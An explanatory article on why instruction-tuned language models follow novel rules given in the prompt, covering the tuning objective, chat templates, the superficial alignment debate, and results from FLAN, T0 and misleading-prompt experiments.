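# How instruction tuning leads language models to follow new rules given in the prompt

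## Instruction tuning, and what it means to follow a new rule

Instruction tuning is a stage in training large language models. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on pairs of instructions and desired responses. Afterwards, the model answers questions, carries out requests and usually follows rules in its prompt, the text it receives as input. It often follows even rules invented after its training, such as an odd output format, a shop's new refund policy or a ban on the letter "e". The tuning examples cannot have included these rules, and researchers disagree about why the model follows them. Some hold that the model had the ability before tuning, which only brings it out, while others hold that tuning gives the model a general tendency to treat stated rules as binding.

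### Predicting text and answering requests

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a token is chosen using those probabilities and added to the end, and the process repeats. In pretraining, the first training stage, developers adjust the model's parameters until it gives high probability to the actual next token across a very large body of web pages, books, papers and code. The result is called a base model.

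That procedure does not distinguish requests from other text. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt et al., 2024) gives the example that a base model may continue "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with "Give me a recipe for cake". On the web, such a line often appears in a list of similar lines, where the most likely next line is another request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a base model might follow "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described a subtler failure to Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

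Sometimes a base model gives the right answer but then keeps generating text. Lambert shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The continuation starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. The model could supply the correct name, but it had not been trained to give a single answer and stop.

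A base model's mistakes are therefore hard to interpret. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) points out that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers, each followed by an explanation of the error. A base model that continues a quiz question with a wrong answer may be accurately reproducing that pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

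The distinction between base and tuned models has become less clear since then. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that comes before any post-training (everything after pretraining). About 6% of those tokens come from two collections of instruction data. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a base model whose second pretraining stage also includes question-answer and instruction-following data. "Base model" still means a model that hasn't been deliberately trained as an assistant, but when a recent one follows a rule, it may have learned to do so partly from instruction data and not only from ordinary web text.

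### The tuning objective and the chat template

Instruction tuning keeps the machinery of pretraining and changes the data. Given k pairs of instructions and responses, training searches for parameters that minimize

(1/k) Σ −log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

Here p(response | instruction) is the probability that the model assigns to the response given the instruction. That probability is a product with one factor for each token of the response, so its negative logarithm is a sum with one penalty per token. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7, and a token that it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. Developers mask out the instruction's tokens so that these add no penalty, and the model learns to respond to users rather than to predict what they will write.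 Lambert notes that the loss function is otherwise the same as in pretraining, though batches are typically smaller and the learning rate is typically one or two orders of magnitude lower.

Suppose a tuning example pairs "Answer in one sentence" and a question with a one-sentence answer. Training makes the words of that answer more probable after that instruction and question. The model may or may not also learn to obey "Answer in two sentences", or a rule unlike any in the data, depending on how the network generalizes. The formula has no term for obedience, so a model can minimize the loss whether or not it follows these other rules.

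Each pair goes into the model inside a fixed layout, the chat template. Special tokens, which should rarely appear in ordinary text, mark where the user's and the assistant's messages begin and end. Many templates also have a place at the top for a system prompt, which is text written by whoever deploys the model and often contains rules. When someone uses the tuned model, software puts their message in the same layout and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates from there. In the tuning data, the text after that marker always carries out the instruction successfully, and Chan and colleagues argue that the marker becomes a cue to do the same. *Gemma* (2024), a report on Google's open models, warns that a prompt without the template is unlike what the tuned model saw in training and will very likely produce worse text.

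A model also has to learn from training when to stop. Responses in the tuning data end with a designated token, and the model learns to produce that token when its own response is complete. The software then halts generation. Without the token, a model might give the tiramisu recipe and then write another request, as if continuing a list. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new end-of-turn token because the existing end-of-text token might have picked up other meanings in pretraining.

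Commercial chatbots receive further training after instruction tuning. InstructGPT's developers followed the demonstrations with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores were based on human rankings. Later systems add rewards from automatic checks. Instruction tuning is therefore only one possible reason a finished chatbot obeys a strange rule.

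### An invented rule

A prompt might include the rule "End every sentence with the name of a river unless the user mentions money." This is an in-context rule, meaning a rule that the prompt states and the model should apply in its output. It is also a constraint, meaning a rule about the form or content of a response. Presumably no tuning dataset contains this particular rule.

Suppose the prompt contains the rule and the user asks why bread rises. A base model might add another rule, such as "Begin every paragraph with the name of a mountain unless the user mentions food", as if the text were the instructions for a game. Or it might discuss bread without naming any rivers. A tuned model might write, "Yeast in the dough feeds on sugar and gives off gas, Danube. The gas stretches the dough into bubbles, Orinoco." If the user then asks what a loaf costs, the model should stop adding river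 names.

The model has to treat the sentence about rivers as a rule to apply rather than text to continue. It has to keep following the rule from one sentence to the next, check the exception against what the user wrote, and produce a word that fluent prose would never have at that spot. The exception is also vague. "Is it expensive?" contains no word for money, and a mention of money five messages ago may or may not still count. A program could compare the sentence endings with a list of rivers, but it would struggle to judge the exception, which takes common sense.

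### Grades of novelty

"A rule the model never met" can mean several things, and success in one sense is easy to mistake for success in another.

| What is new | What the tuning data contained | What the test asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Put a river's name at the end of each sentence" | The same rule in other words |
| Task type | Translation and summarization | Sorting complaints by department |
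| Values within a known constraint | Sentences that end with a colour or an animal | Sentences that end with a river |
| Constraint | Word limits and required keywords | Any rule about how sentences end |
| Conflict with a trained habit | Careful, correctly spelled responses | A misspelling in every third word |

Much of the early work, including work on the models FLAN and T0, concerned new task types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) instead examines constraints. It distinguishes those included in training from those left out, and treats unfamiliar values of a familiar constraint as a separate problem.

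The rows are not ordered by difficulty. A model that has practised word limits of up to 100 may do poorly with a limit of 700 yet follow an easy constraint of a new kind. Each success also has a simple explanation that does not carry over to the other rows. Recognizing a paraphrase may only require matching it to a known rule, and a task that is new to tuning may have been common on the web. Following a rule that leaves the writing no worse is little evidence that the model will follow one that forces it to write badly. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) illustrates the general point with its authors, who can follow instructions but could not carry out instructions in an alien language without some way of representing what those instructions meant.

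Pretraining complicates every row, because a model may have already seen in pretraining what its tuning data lacks. A model tuned only on poems, for example, has still seen many recipes in its pretraining text, as Hewitt and colleagues observe. The river rule is a fair test because it is so arbitrary, though it is new only as a combination of familiar parts (rivers, sentence endings, "unless").

### Ability, disposition and staying power

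If a model is given the river rule and writes ordinary sentences, it may be unable to apply the rule, or it may be able to but have failed to follow the instruction. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word "tried" needs a concrete meaning for a language model, and in practice researchers look for ways to bring out an ability, such as better prompts or a little training, which they call elicitation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives base models three worked examples before the test question, because such models do not reliably follow an instruction alone and their failure to follow it could be mistaken for a lack of ability.

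A model's disposition to follow a rule, meaning what it does when simply given the rule, is separate from its ability to follow it. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 could perform tasks such as answering questions about code if the prompt was careful enough, but usually did not do so when instructed to. A model can also treat a rule as binding but apply it wrongly. For example, a model told to end every sentence with a river might name a mountain each time, mistaking it for a river.

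*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls tendencies of this kind "propensities" and notes that, unlike an ability, a propensity can do harm when it is too strong as well as when it is too weak. For example, a model too inclined to follow rules might be asked to summarize a document that contains the river rule, and return a summary full of rivers. Part of following rules well is therefore recognizing which ones apply.

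A model may be able and disposed to follow the rule and still fail to keep to it. In a long answer, it may drift back to ordinary prose after the fourth paragraph and end fewer sentences with rivers. The user may ask for the exact words of a poem whose lines do not end in rivers, or may tell the model to stop using rivers when the system prompt requires them. A short demonstration on an easy question provides almost no evidence about these cases, which matter most to someone who has put a policy into a system prompt and expects it to hold.

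### Two accounts of what tuning does

The superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, states that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that tuning (which they call "alignment") teaches the model which of the many formats it can already produce to use with users. They infer that a rather small set of examples should be enough for tuning. OpenAI's earlier announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described the training as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, and reasoned that a procedure with less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining could teach the model little that was new. Lambert, who calls this the elicitation view, compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, which a team can make much faster over a season without replacing the chassis.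 *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) allows that many forms of instruction following and format control may fit this view, as behaviour that the base model can already produce and that tuning makes more reliable.

The account would explain the river rule roughly as follows. Pretraining text contains many rules followed by text that complies with them, such as games with sample rounds, style guides with examples, and programming exercises with solutions. Tuning makes the model produce that kind of text by default. If so, a few tuning examples should be enough, and a well-chosen prompt should get a base model to follow the rule about as well without any tuning. No amount of light tuning should enable a model to follow a rule if pretraining never supplied the component skills.

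Critics of the hypothesis object partly to its wording. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that nobody has defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" precisely. Supporters have variously cited how few examples tuning needs, how few parameters it has to change and how much a prompt alone can do, without showing that these are the same thing. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call it "at best, an over-simplification", and *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that a large part of alignment, but not all of it, is superficial. Lambert thinks the elicitation view suits light post-training but fits much less well now that developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Much of this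 criticism concerns mathematics, reasoning and new knowledge, so it applies less directly to a rule whose component skills are easy.

On the disposition view, tuning installs a general tendency to treat rules stated in the prompt as binding. In *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, Kumar (2026) says that a model acquires through fine-tuning an internal policy of treating inputs as instructions, and with it a general skill of following them. Kumar focuses mainly on people, who can often carry out a new set of rules correctly at the first attempt, whereas macaques need many trials to learn even a simple association. Kumar proposes that evolution gave humans this skill, much as tuning gives it to models. The analogy is not evidence about neural networks, but it identifies the behaviour that needs explaining, which is correct execution on the first try from a description alone. Ouyang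 and colleagues had earlier suggested, more cautiously, that their models might "generalize the notion of 'following instructions.'"

If this view is right, practice with some rules should improve obedience to unrelated ones, and a wide variety of instructions should help more than additional examples of the same few. A stated rule should have some effect even when it conflicts with the model's habits. Removing the instructions from the tuning data and leaving only the responses should make the model much worse at following rules, because the model is supposed to be learning the link between instruction and response.

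Both views may be true. The superficial alignment hypothesis is mainly about where abilities come from and how little tuning adds, and the disposition view is about what the addition does. The disposition to treat rules in the prompt as binding is simple to describe. A network that already understands rivers, sentences and exceptions might need only a small adjustment to acquire it, and the effect would extend to every rule the network can understand. Hewitt and colleagues similarly hypothesize that very simple changes to a model's output probabilities can be enough to make it follow instructions in general.

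The views do conflict if "format" means only the formats shown in the tuning examples. No tuning example ends its sentences with rivers, so a model that only chose among those formats could not follow the river rule. A defender of the hypothesis would have to say that tuning selects something broader, the kind of text in which people get what they ask for. The two sides would then agree on most of what happens with the river rule. They would still disagree about whether a tuned model follows a stated rule more reliably than a well-prompted base model when something favours breaking it.

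## Training on many described tasks: FLAN and T0

In September and October 2021, two groups published nearly the same experiment. Google tuned a model called FLAN, and BigScience, an open collaboration of about 600 researchers, tuned one called T0. Each group tuned a pretrained model on dozens of language tasks described in words, then tested it on types of task held out from the tuning, with little more than a description of each task in the prompt. If tuning teaches a model to follow task descriptions in general, the effect should also appear on the held-out types. Current models score far higher than FLAN and T0, but the comparisons between models that differ in a single respect are still useful.

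### Building FLAN

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, started with LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter base model that Google had pretrained on web pages, code, dialogue and Wikipedia. They gathered 62 existing datasets, most of which other researchers had built to train or test a single language skill, and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and summarization.

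Such datasets contain no instructions. A film-review dataset, for example, is a list of labelled reviews. For each dataset, the researchers therefore wrote ten templates that turned an example into a request, such as a question about whether a review is positive or negative. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a review with a given sentiment. During tuning, each example got a randomly chosen template. When the answer had to come from a fixed set, the prompt ended with the word "OPTIONS" and a list of the permitted answers. Tuning took about 60 hours and used less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining.

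Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if tuning had included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. They therefore tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested, so "FLAN" refers to a family of models. Their standard was stricter than that of some earlier studies, which required only that the model had not trained on that particular dataset, even if it had trained on the same task with another one.

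### One held-out task, start to finish

In natural language inference, the model receives a premise and a hypothesis and has to decide whether the hypothesis follows. One item has the premise "At my age you will probably have learnt one lesson" and the hypothesis "It's not certain how many lessons you'll learn by your thirties." FLAN's prompt labels the two statements and includes the question "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" The GPT-3 prompt for the same item looks like a quiz someone might have posted online. It puts "question:" between the two statements, adds "true, false, or neither?" and ends with "answer:", so that the most likely continuation is an answer.

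The FLAN model in this test had been trained on translation, sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and several other tasks, each given as a written request. The researchers had left out the inference cluster, and also the paraphrase cluster because they thought spotting paraphrases was too similar to inference.

LaMDA-PT's pretraining data presumably included many arguments about what follows from what, and it certainly included some of the test material. In two of the inference datasets, almost every item overlapped with the pretraining text because the premises came from Wikipedia. The overlaps were nearly always in the premises rather than the hypotheses, so the pretraining data probably didn't include the answers.

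FLAN could do a task from a description alone, though considerably worse than a model trained on that task. On RTE, an inference dataset with two possible answers, FLAN averaged 78.3% across its templates. GPT-3, a larger model, had scored 63.5% without examples, and a model trained on RTE had scored 92.5%. On ANLI R1, a harder dataset with three possible answers, FLAN scored 47.7%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

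### Overall results, and what the base model could already do

In the main result, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both worked "zero-shot", meaning without worked examples in the prompt. The count slightly favours FLAN because, for each dataset, it uses the template that did best on a separate set of labelled questions, which someone with a truly new task would not have.

Instruction tuning did little for tasks that amount to continuing a text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, many of which ask the model to finish a sentence or paragraph. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the base model scored 57.0% and FLAN 56.4%. Wei and colleagues attribute this to instructions being largely redundant when the task is the one the model learned in pretraining.

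The paper also reports the base model's scores when its prompt included a few worked examples, and these scores are directly relevant to the dispute between the two views.

| Test | Base model, no examples | Base model, five examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), % correct | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| French to English, translation score | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
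| Inference (ANLI R1), % correct | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

For sentiment and translation, five examples improved the base model almost exactly as much as tuning did. The base model already had the ability, and the tuned model needed only a request to use it, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. For inference, examples did not help the base model, but tuning added eight points. Practice on other tasks may have taught FLAN something about comparing sentences, or five examples may be a poor way to explain inference, and the results in the table are consistent with both explanations.

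The low scores of the base model, LaMDA-PT, when given no examples also depend on the prompts it received. Wei and colleagues used GPT-3's prompts because FLAN's barely worked on it. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, LaMDA-PT wrote that the dog runs after the cat instead of translating the sentence.

### Three ablations

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient to see how much it mattered. Wei and colleagues ran three main ones.

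In one experiment, the FLAN researchers varied the number of task clusters used for tuning. They held out inference, common sense and closed-book question answering (questions that the model must answer from memory), then tuned models on between one and seven of the remaining clusters. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose as clusters were added and had not levelled off at seven. Only sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. Adding datasets within a cluster also helped. Adding templates for the same dataset made almost no difference, which surprised the researchers, who had written ten per dataset to keep the model from depending on any particular wording.

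Another ablation varied model size from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Tuning clearly improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but made it worse at 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks used up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions.

The remaining ablation removed the instructions from the tuning data. One version of the data contained only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. Another version added the task and dataset names before each input, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". The researchers then tested all the models on held-out clusters.

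| Tuning data | Test prompt | Inference | Reading | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs and outputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset tags | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset tags | Dataset tags | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

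This is the paper's strongest evidence that tuning taught the model something about instructions. When training left out the instructions, the average score fell by 18 points with bare inputs and by more than 8 with tags, even though the models still practised on the same sentences with the same correct answers. If FLAN had succeeded on held-out tasks only because practice on dozens of language tasks makes a network better at language tasks in general, removing the instructions should have made little difference. The ablations on clusters and size cannot distinguish between these explanations, since more clusters mean more practice of every kind and a larger model is better at nearly everything.

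The comparison has weaknesses because neither control keeps the test wording the same while also keeping the format familiar. A model tuned on bare inputs learns to guess the task from the input and sees its first instruction at test time, so it might do badly just because the prompt looks strange. Models tuned and tested with tags avoid that problem, but a tag gives the model less information about a new task than a sentence does. Models given tags also outperform those given instructions in the inference column, an exception that Wei and colleagues trace mostly to one dataset with only 56 questions.

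A larger experiment found a similar effect. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors. Each task had a written definition, 57 words long on average. The researchers tuned 3-billion-parameter models on 757 of the tasks, tested them on held-out task types, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by overlap with reference answers. A model tuned on definitions scored 45.0 and one tuned on short task labels scored 33.3 when both were given definitions in the test.

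They also tuned a model on prompts that showed one worked example and no definition. When it had to work from definitions, that model scored 22.1, well below the one tuned on labels. A model tuned on definitions also did poorly when it had only examples, although a model tuned on both together handled either. Practice with one kind of specification mostly didn't help with the other, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the disposition view, in which tuning produces a general readiness to do whatever the prompt specifies. These models seem instead to have learned to use particular kinds of task description.

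These results do not show that a tuned model uses the meaning of an instruction. It might recognize the form of a request and infer the task from that. Other researchers tested this possibility with misleading prompts.

### T0 and the public prompt collection

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, asked whether a much smaller model could do the same. Their model, T0, has 11 billion parameters, about a twelfth as many as FLAN. T0 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network reads the prompt and another writes the answer, whereas FLAN, like GPT-3, is a decoder-only model, which handles the prompt and answer as one continuous text. T0 is based on Google's T5, which was trained mainly to fill in missing pieces of text and then, for a shorter period, to predict the next token.

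Thirty-six contributors from 24 institutions answered an open call and wrote T0's prompts with a purpose-built tool. Their collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. Contributors could write prompts however they liked, as long as a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task could understand them. The prompts were more varied and less plain than FLAN's templates. For example, one prompt for detecting duplicate questions is written from the point of view of an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

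Sanh and colleagues tuned one main model on all but four types of task: inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right ending for a passage, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Unlike the FLAN researchers, they kept paraphrase detection in the tuning data when they tested inference. They argued that a paraphrase must hold in both directions but an entailment in only one, and cited an earlier finding that training on a paraphrase dataset made a model slightly worse at RTE. FLAN's and T0's inference scores therefore rest on different definitions of a new task.

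T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger. The comparison was also fairer than FLAN's in one respect, because T0's score on each dataset is the median over all of that dataset's prompts. The team then tested three T0 variants, trained on different numbers of datasets, on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of deliberately unusual tests that includes logic-grid puzzles and telling true statements from common misconceptions. On 13 of the 14, at least one variant beat every baseline model. The variant trained on the most datasets usually did best.

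T0 scored far higher than its own base model on some tasks. On RTE, the base model averaged 53.0%, close to chance, and T0 averaged 80.8%. On StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, the averages were 48.2% and 92.4%. Large gains like these may come mostly from understanding the prompts better rather than from new abilities, because the base model received the same instruction-style prompts as T0, and base models handle such prompts badly. When Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten of their RTE prompts, its accuracy was close to chance on nine of them, although it had scored 63.5% with its developers' preferred wording.

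T0 scored lower than GPT-3 on only two datasets, HellaSwag and Winogrande (a test of pronoun reference). Both resemble plain text continuation. When the researchers deleted the instruction from the HellaSwag prompts, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.7% to 57.9%. The same change did not help on Winogrande.

Using more prompts per dataset helped T0, though it had given FLAN almost no benefit. Even one prompt per dataset produced a substantial improvement over the base model. Going from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the gap between good and bad wordings on 7. Adding prompts that reversed the task raised the median on 9. Sanh and colleagues suspected that T0's prompts helped because they were more varied than FLAN's, but did not test this. Training on more datasets also raised the median scores, but did not reliably make the model less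 sensitive to wording.

Sanh and colleagues chose to "remain agnostic as to why prompts support generalization." The leading explanation at the time was that models learn to understand prompts as task instructions, but other researchers had recently challenged it.

### Whether small models can learn it

FLAN's finding that tuning harms models of 8 billion parameters and below did not hold as a general rule. Sanh and colleagues were the first to dispute it, saying that their 3-billion-parameter T0 also improved on its base model. Their full results list the small T0 beside the untuned 11-billion-parameter model. The small T0 was clearly ahead on 5 of the 11 datasets, with 84.0% against 48.2% on StoryCloze. On the other 6, the two models' averages were within one percentage point, and both were close to chance. Tuning therefore seems to have helped on the first 5, unless the small base model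 was already better than the large one.

Model design probably accounts for some of the disagreement. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) compared several designs with similar pretraining budgets, then tuned each the way T0 was tuned. Before tuning, among models pretrained to continue text, decoder-only models did best and encoder-decoder models did far worse. After tuning, the best model was an encoder-decoder pretrained to fill in gaps in text, which is roughly T0's design. A model's performance on prompts before tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much it will improve.

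The fullest evidence on model size comes from Flan-T5, a family of models that Chung and colleagues at Google introduced in 2022. In *The Flan Collection*, a study of how Flan-T5 worked, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned five sizes of T5, the largest with 11 billion parameters, on random subsets of between 8 tasks and the full 1,836. They tested the models on MMLU, a held-out set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised scores by a similar amount, and only the smallest model, T5-Small, peaked before the full set. The next size up, with roughly a quarter of a billion parameters, was still improving at 1,836 tasks, although FLAN's results would suggest that a model this small had no capacity left.

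A weaker version of the limited-capacity idea still holds. On tasks in the tuning data, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then slipped as additional tasks took up capacity, with smaller declines in larger models.

Good tuning could also make up for a large difference in size. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 50.3% on MMLU without examples, while the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML-Max, tuned on largely the same tasks, scored 49.1%. Similarly, *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) reports that, among multilingual models, the 13-billion-parameter mT0 outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ on held-out tasks. The models in each pair also differ in design and pretraining, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of tuning, but they do show that models much smaller than 100 billion parameters can benefit from it.

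There may still be a minimum scale below which instruction tuning does little for zero-shot performance. *CLASS-IT* (2025) describes instruction tuning of very small models pretrained on roughly as much text as a child might encounter. Tuning helped somewhat if the models were then trained further on a specific task, but it brought no comparable improvement in zero-shot tests. Those tests covered grammar and facts, not conversation, so they may have missed whatever the tuning taught.

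### Whether more tasks always help

FLAN's performance was still rising at seven task clusters, so for a while it seemed natural to collect as many tasks as possible. Wang and colleagues extended the trend to 757 training tasks and found the same logarithmic growth. They also found that extra examples of each task stopped helping after 64. A T5 model with under a billion parameters, tuned on all 757 tasks, did about as well as a 3-billion-parameter model tuned on 128. These results fit the disposition view, which predicts that variety should matter more than repetition. They also fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, if 64 examples are enough to show a model which of its existing skills a task requires.

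Training on a variety of tasks was not sufficient, though. T0 had transferred well to new types of task when the prompts came from the same pool as its training prompts, but it barely improved on its base model when other people wrote the prompts. Wang and colleagues also tested it on their own held-out tasks, with a written definition and two worked examples in each prompt. T0 scored 32.3 and its base model 30.2, while copying the answer from one of the worked examples would have scored 28.5. Tk-Instruct, their own model of the same size, scored 62.0. They suspected that T0 did poorly because the instructions were very different in style from its training prompts.

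Later studies suggest that adding training tasks does not always help. *InstructDial* (2022), which tuned models on dialogue tasks, found that some unseen tasks did not benefit and that adding a few training tasks lowered the score on one of them. *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* (2023) argues that the kind of training tasks may matter more than their number. Longpre and colleagues found that data sources differed greatly in value, with the FLAN and T0 collections contributing most to MMLU scores and dialogue and programming tasks least. They warn that going beyond 1,800 tasks may not help without attention to diversity and quality.

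Like the FLAN and T0 teams, Longpre and colleagues included tasks turned around, such as writing the question that goes with a given answer. When they left these out, the average on familiar tasks without examples stayed at 73.8%, but the MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. Turned-around tasks may help by making the instruction informative. If every tuning prompt that contains a review calls for a rating, a model can learn to produce a rating from any review, regardless of the instruction. That shortcut is less reliable when some prompts call for a review and others for a rating. Longpre and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the turned-around tasks may have helped simply by adding variety.

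### How far a held-out task is from an invented rule

FLAN and T0 show that tuning on described tasks can improve performance on types of task that the tuning data left out. This is much less than following the river rule, because the model had already met tasks like inference in pretraining, even when the tuning data left them out. Sanh and colleagues note that the web contains many lists of trivia questions with answers, which can serve as training data for question answering. They hypothesize that such material plays a large role in what language models can do without examples. Both teams searched their pretraining data for copies of the test items, and on most datasets found little sign that copying had inflated the scores. But a search for copied strings can't find text that uses the same skill in different words, and there must be a lot of such text for common language tasks.

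Sanh and colleagues held out inference partly because people find it intuitive without any training. By contrast, people wouldn't follow an arbitrary rule, such as ending every sentence with the name of a river, unless told to. Such a rule may not match any task that a model has learned to recognize from its description.

The scoring was also lenient. On their held-out datasets, Sanh and colleagues compared the probabilities that T0 gave to the permitted answers and took the highest as its choice. A model that would have rambled or answered in the wrong form could still get full marks, so this method couldn't test whether a model followed a rule about the form of its response. Wang and colleagues had their models write answers freely because they thought this was a more realistic test.

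In a few of FLAN's sample outputs, the instruction is closer to an invented rule. FLAN was given a sentence about John reading a paper and told to change the verb to "eat" and the subject to Noam Chomsky, and it wrote that Noam Chomsky was eating the paper. It failed when asked for the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead. The T0 team had removed prompts that required explicit counting or numerical indexing, so T0 had little training on such rules. Neither team measured how well its model followed unfamiliar constraints. Later researchers tested this directly by training models on some constraints and holding out others.

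## Whether models read the instruction or react to its format

FLAN and T0 could have reached many of their correct answers without using the task descriptions in their prompts. Tuning on dozens of datasets also teaches a model which answers are acceptable and how such prompts usually look, so it can often guess the task from the input. For example, when a prompt contains two statements, a question mark and the options "yes" and "no", the task is usually to decide whether the first statement supports the second. A model that had learned this pattern would do well at natural language inference whatever words came between the statements. It would do badly with the river rule, because a question about bread gives no hint that the answer should mention rivers.

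Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether a model reads the instruction or reacts to its format, because their instructions are accurate and ask for roughly what the input already suggests. Researchers have therefore replaced the instruction with a wrong, irrelevant or empty one and checked whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Misleading and irrelevant prompts

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds for natural language inference.

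| Kind of template | Text added to the premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark that boiling bonito flakes for too long spoils the stock |
| Empty | Nothing |

In most of their experiments, they trained a model on between 4 and 256 labelled examples, all in the same template, and then measured its accuracy on new examples. A person would need few examples if the template gave a good instruction, but would have to work out the task from the labels if it gave a remark about fish stock instead. The models learned just as fast from irrelevant templates as from instructive ones, at every number of examples. The same was true of GPT-3, which got 16 examples in its prompt instead of further training.

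Results for misleading templates were less consistent. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned as fast from the paraphrase question as from a correct one, but more slowly from unrelated questions. An untuned T5 of the same size showed the opposite pattern. Models usually did much worse with empty templates than with any others, so they did need some text in the template.

These experiments are weaker evidence about instruction following than they first appear. If the template contains a question about sports news but the training labels mark entailment, the loss depends only on the labels, so training rewards the model for learning to ignore the question.

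The tests without examples avoid this problem. Only the instruction-tuned models scored well above chance in these tests. The smaller T0 did about equally well with instructive and misleading templates. The 11-billion-parameter T0 did worse with unrelated questions and irrelevant remarks, but not with the paraphrase question. T0++, a version tuned on more datasets, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other kind, so more tuning seems to have made the model more sensitive to what the prompt meant.

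Even T0++ did suspiciously well with some bad prompts. It scored 78% on RTE with a template that asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with "Are we justified in saying". All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ mostly answered the entailment question instead, even though the instruction was clear. It also scored 72% with an irrelevant complaint about the inflections of Middle English. That is perhaps less of a failure, because the prompt gave no usable instruction and the model had to guess the task.

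The answer words mattered more than the question. Webson and Pavlick had models answer with "yes" and "no", near-synonyms such as "agree" and "disagree", arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", or "yes" and "no" swapped. Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, by 22 points after 32 examples. T0 often learned much faster from an irrelevant question with "yes" and "no" than from a correct question with "cat" and "dog". The format explanation predicts this, because familiar answer words would prompt a familiar kind of judgement.

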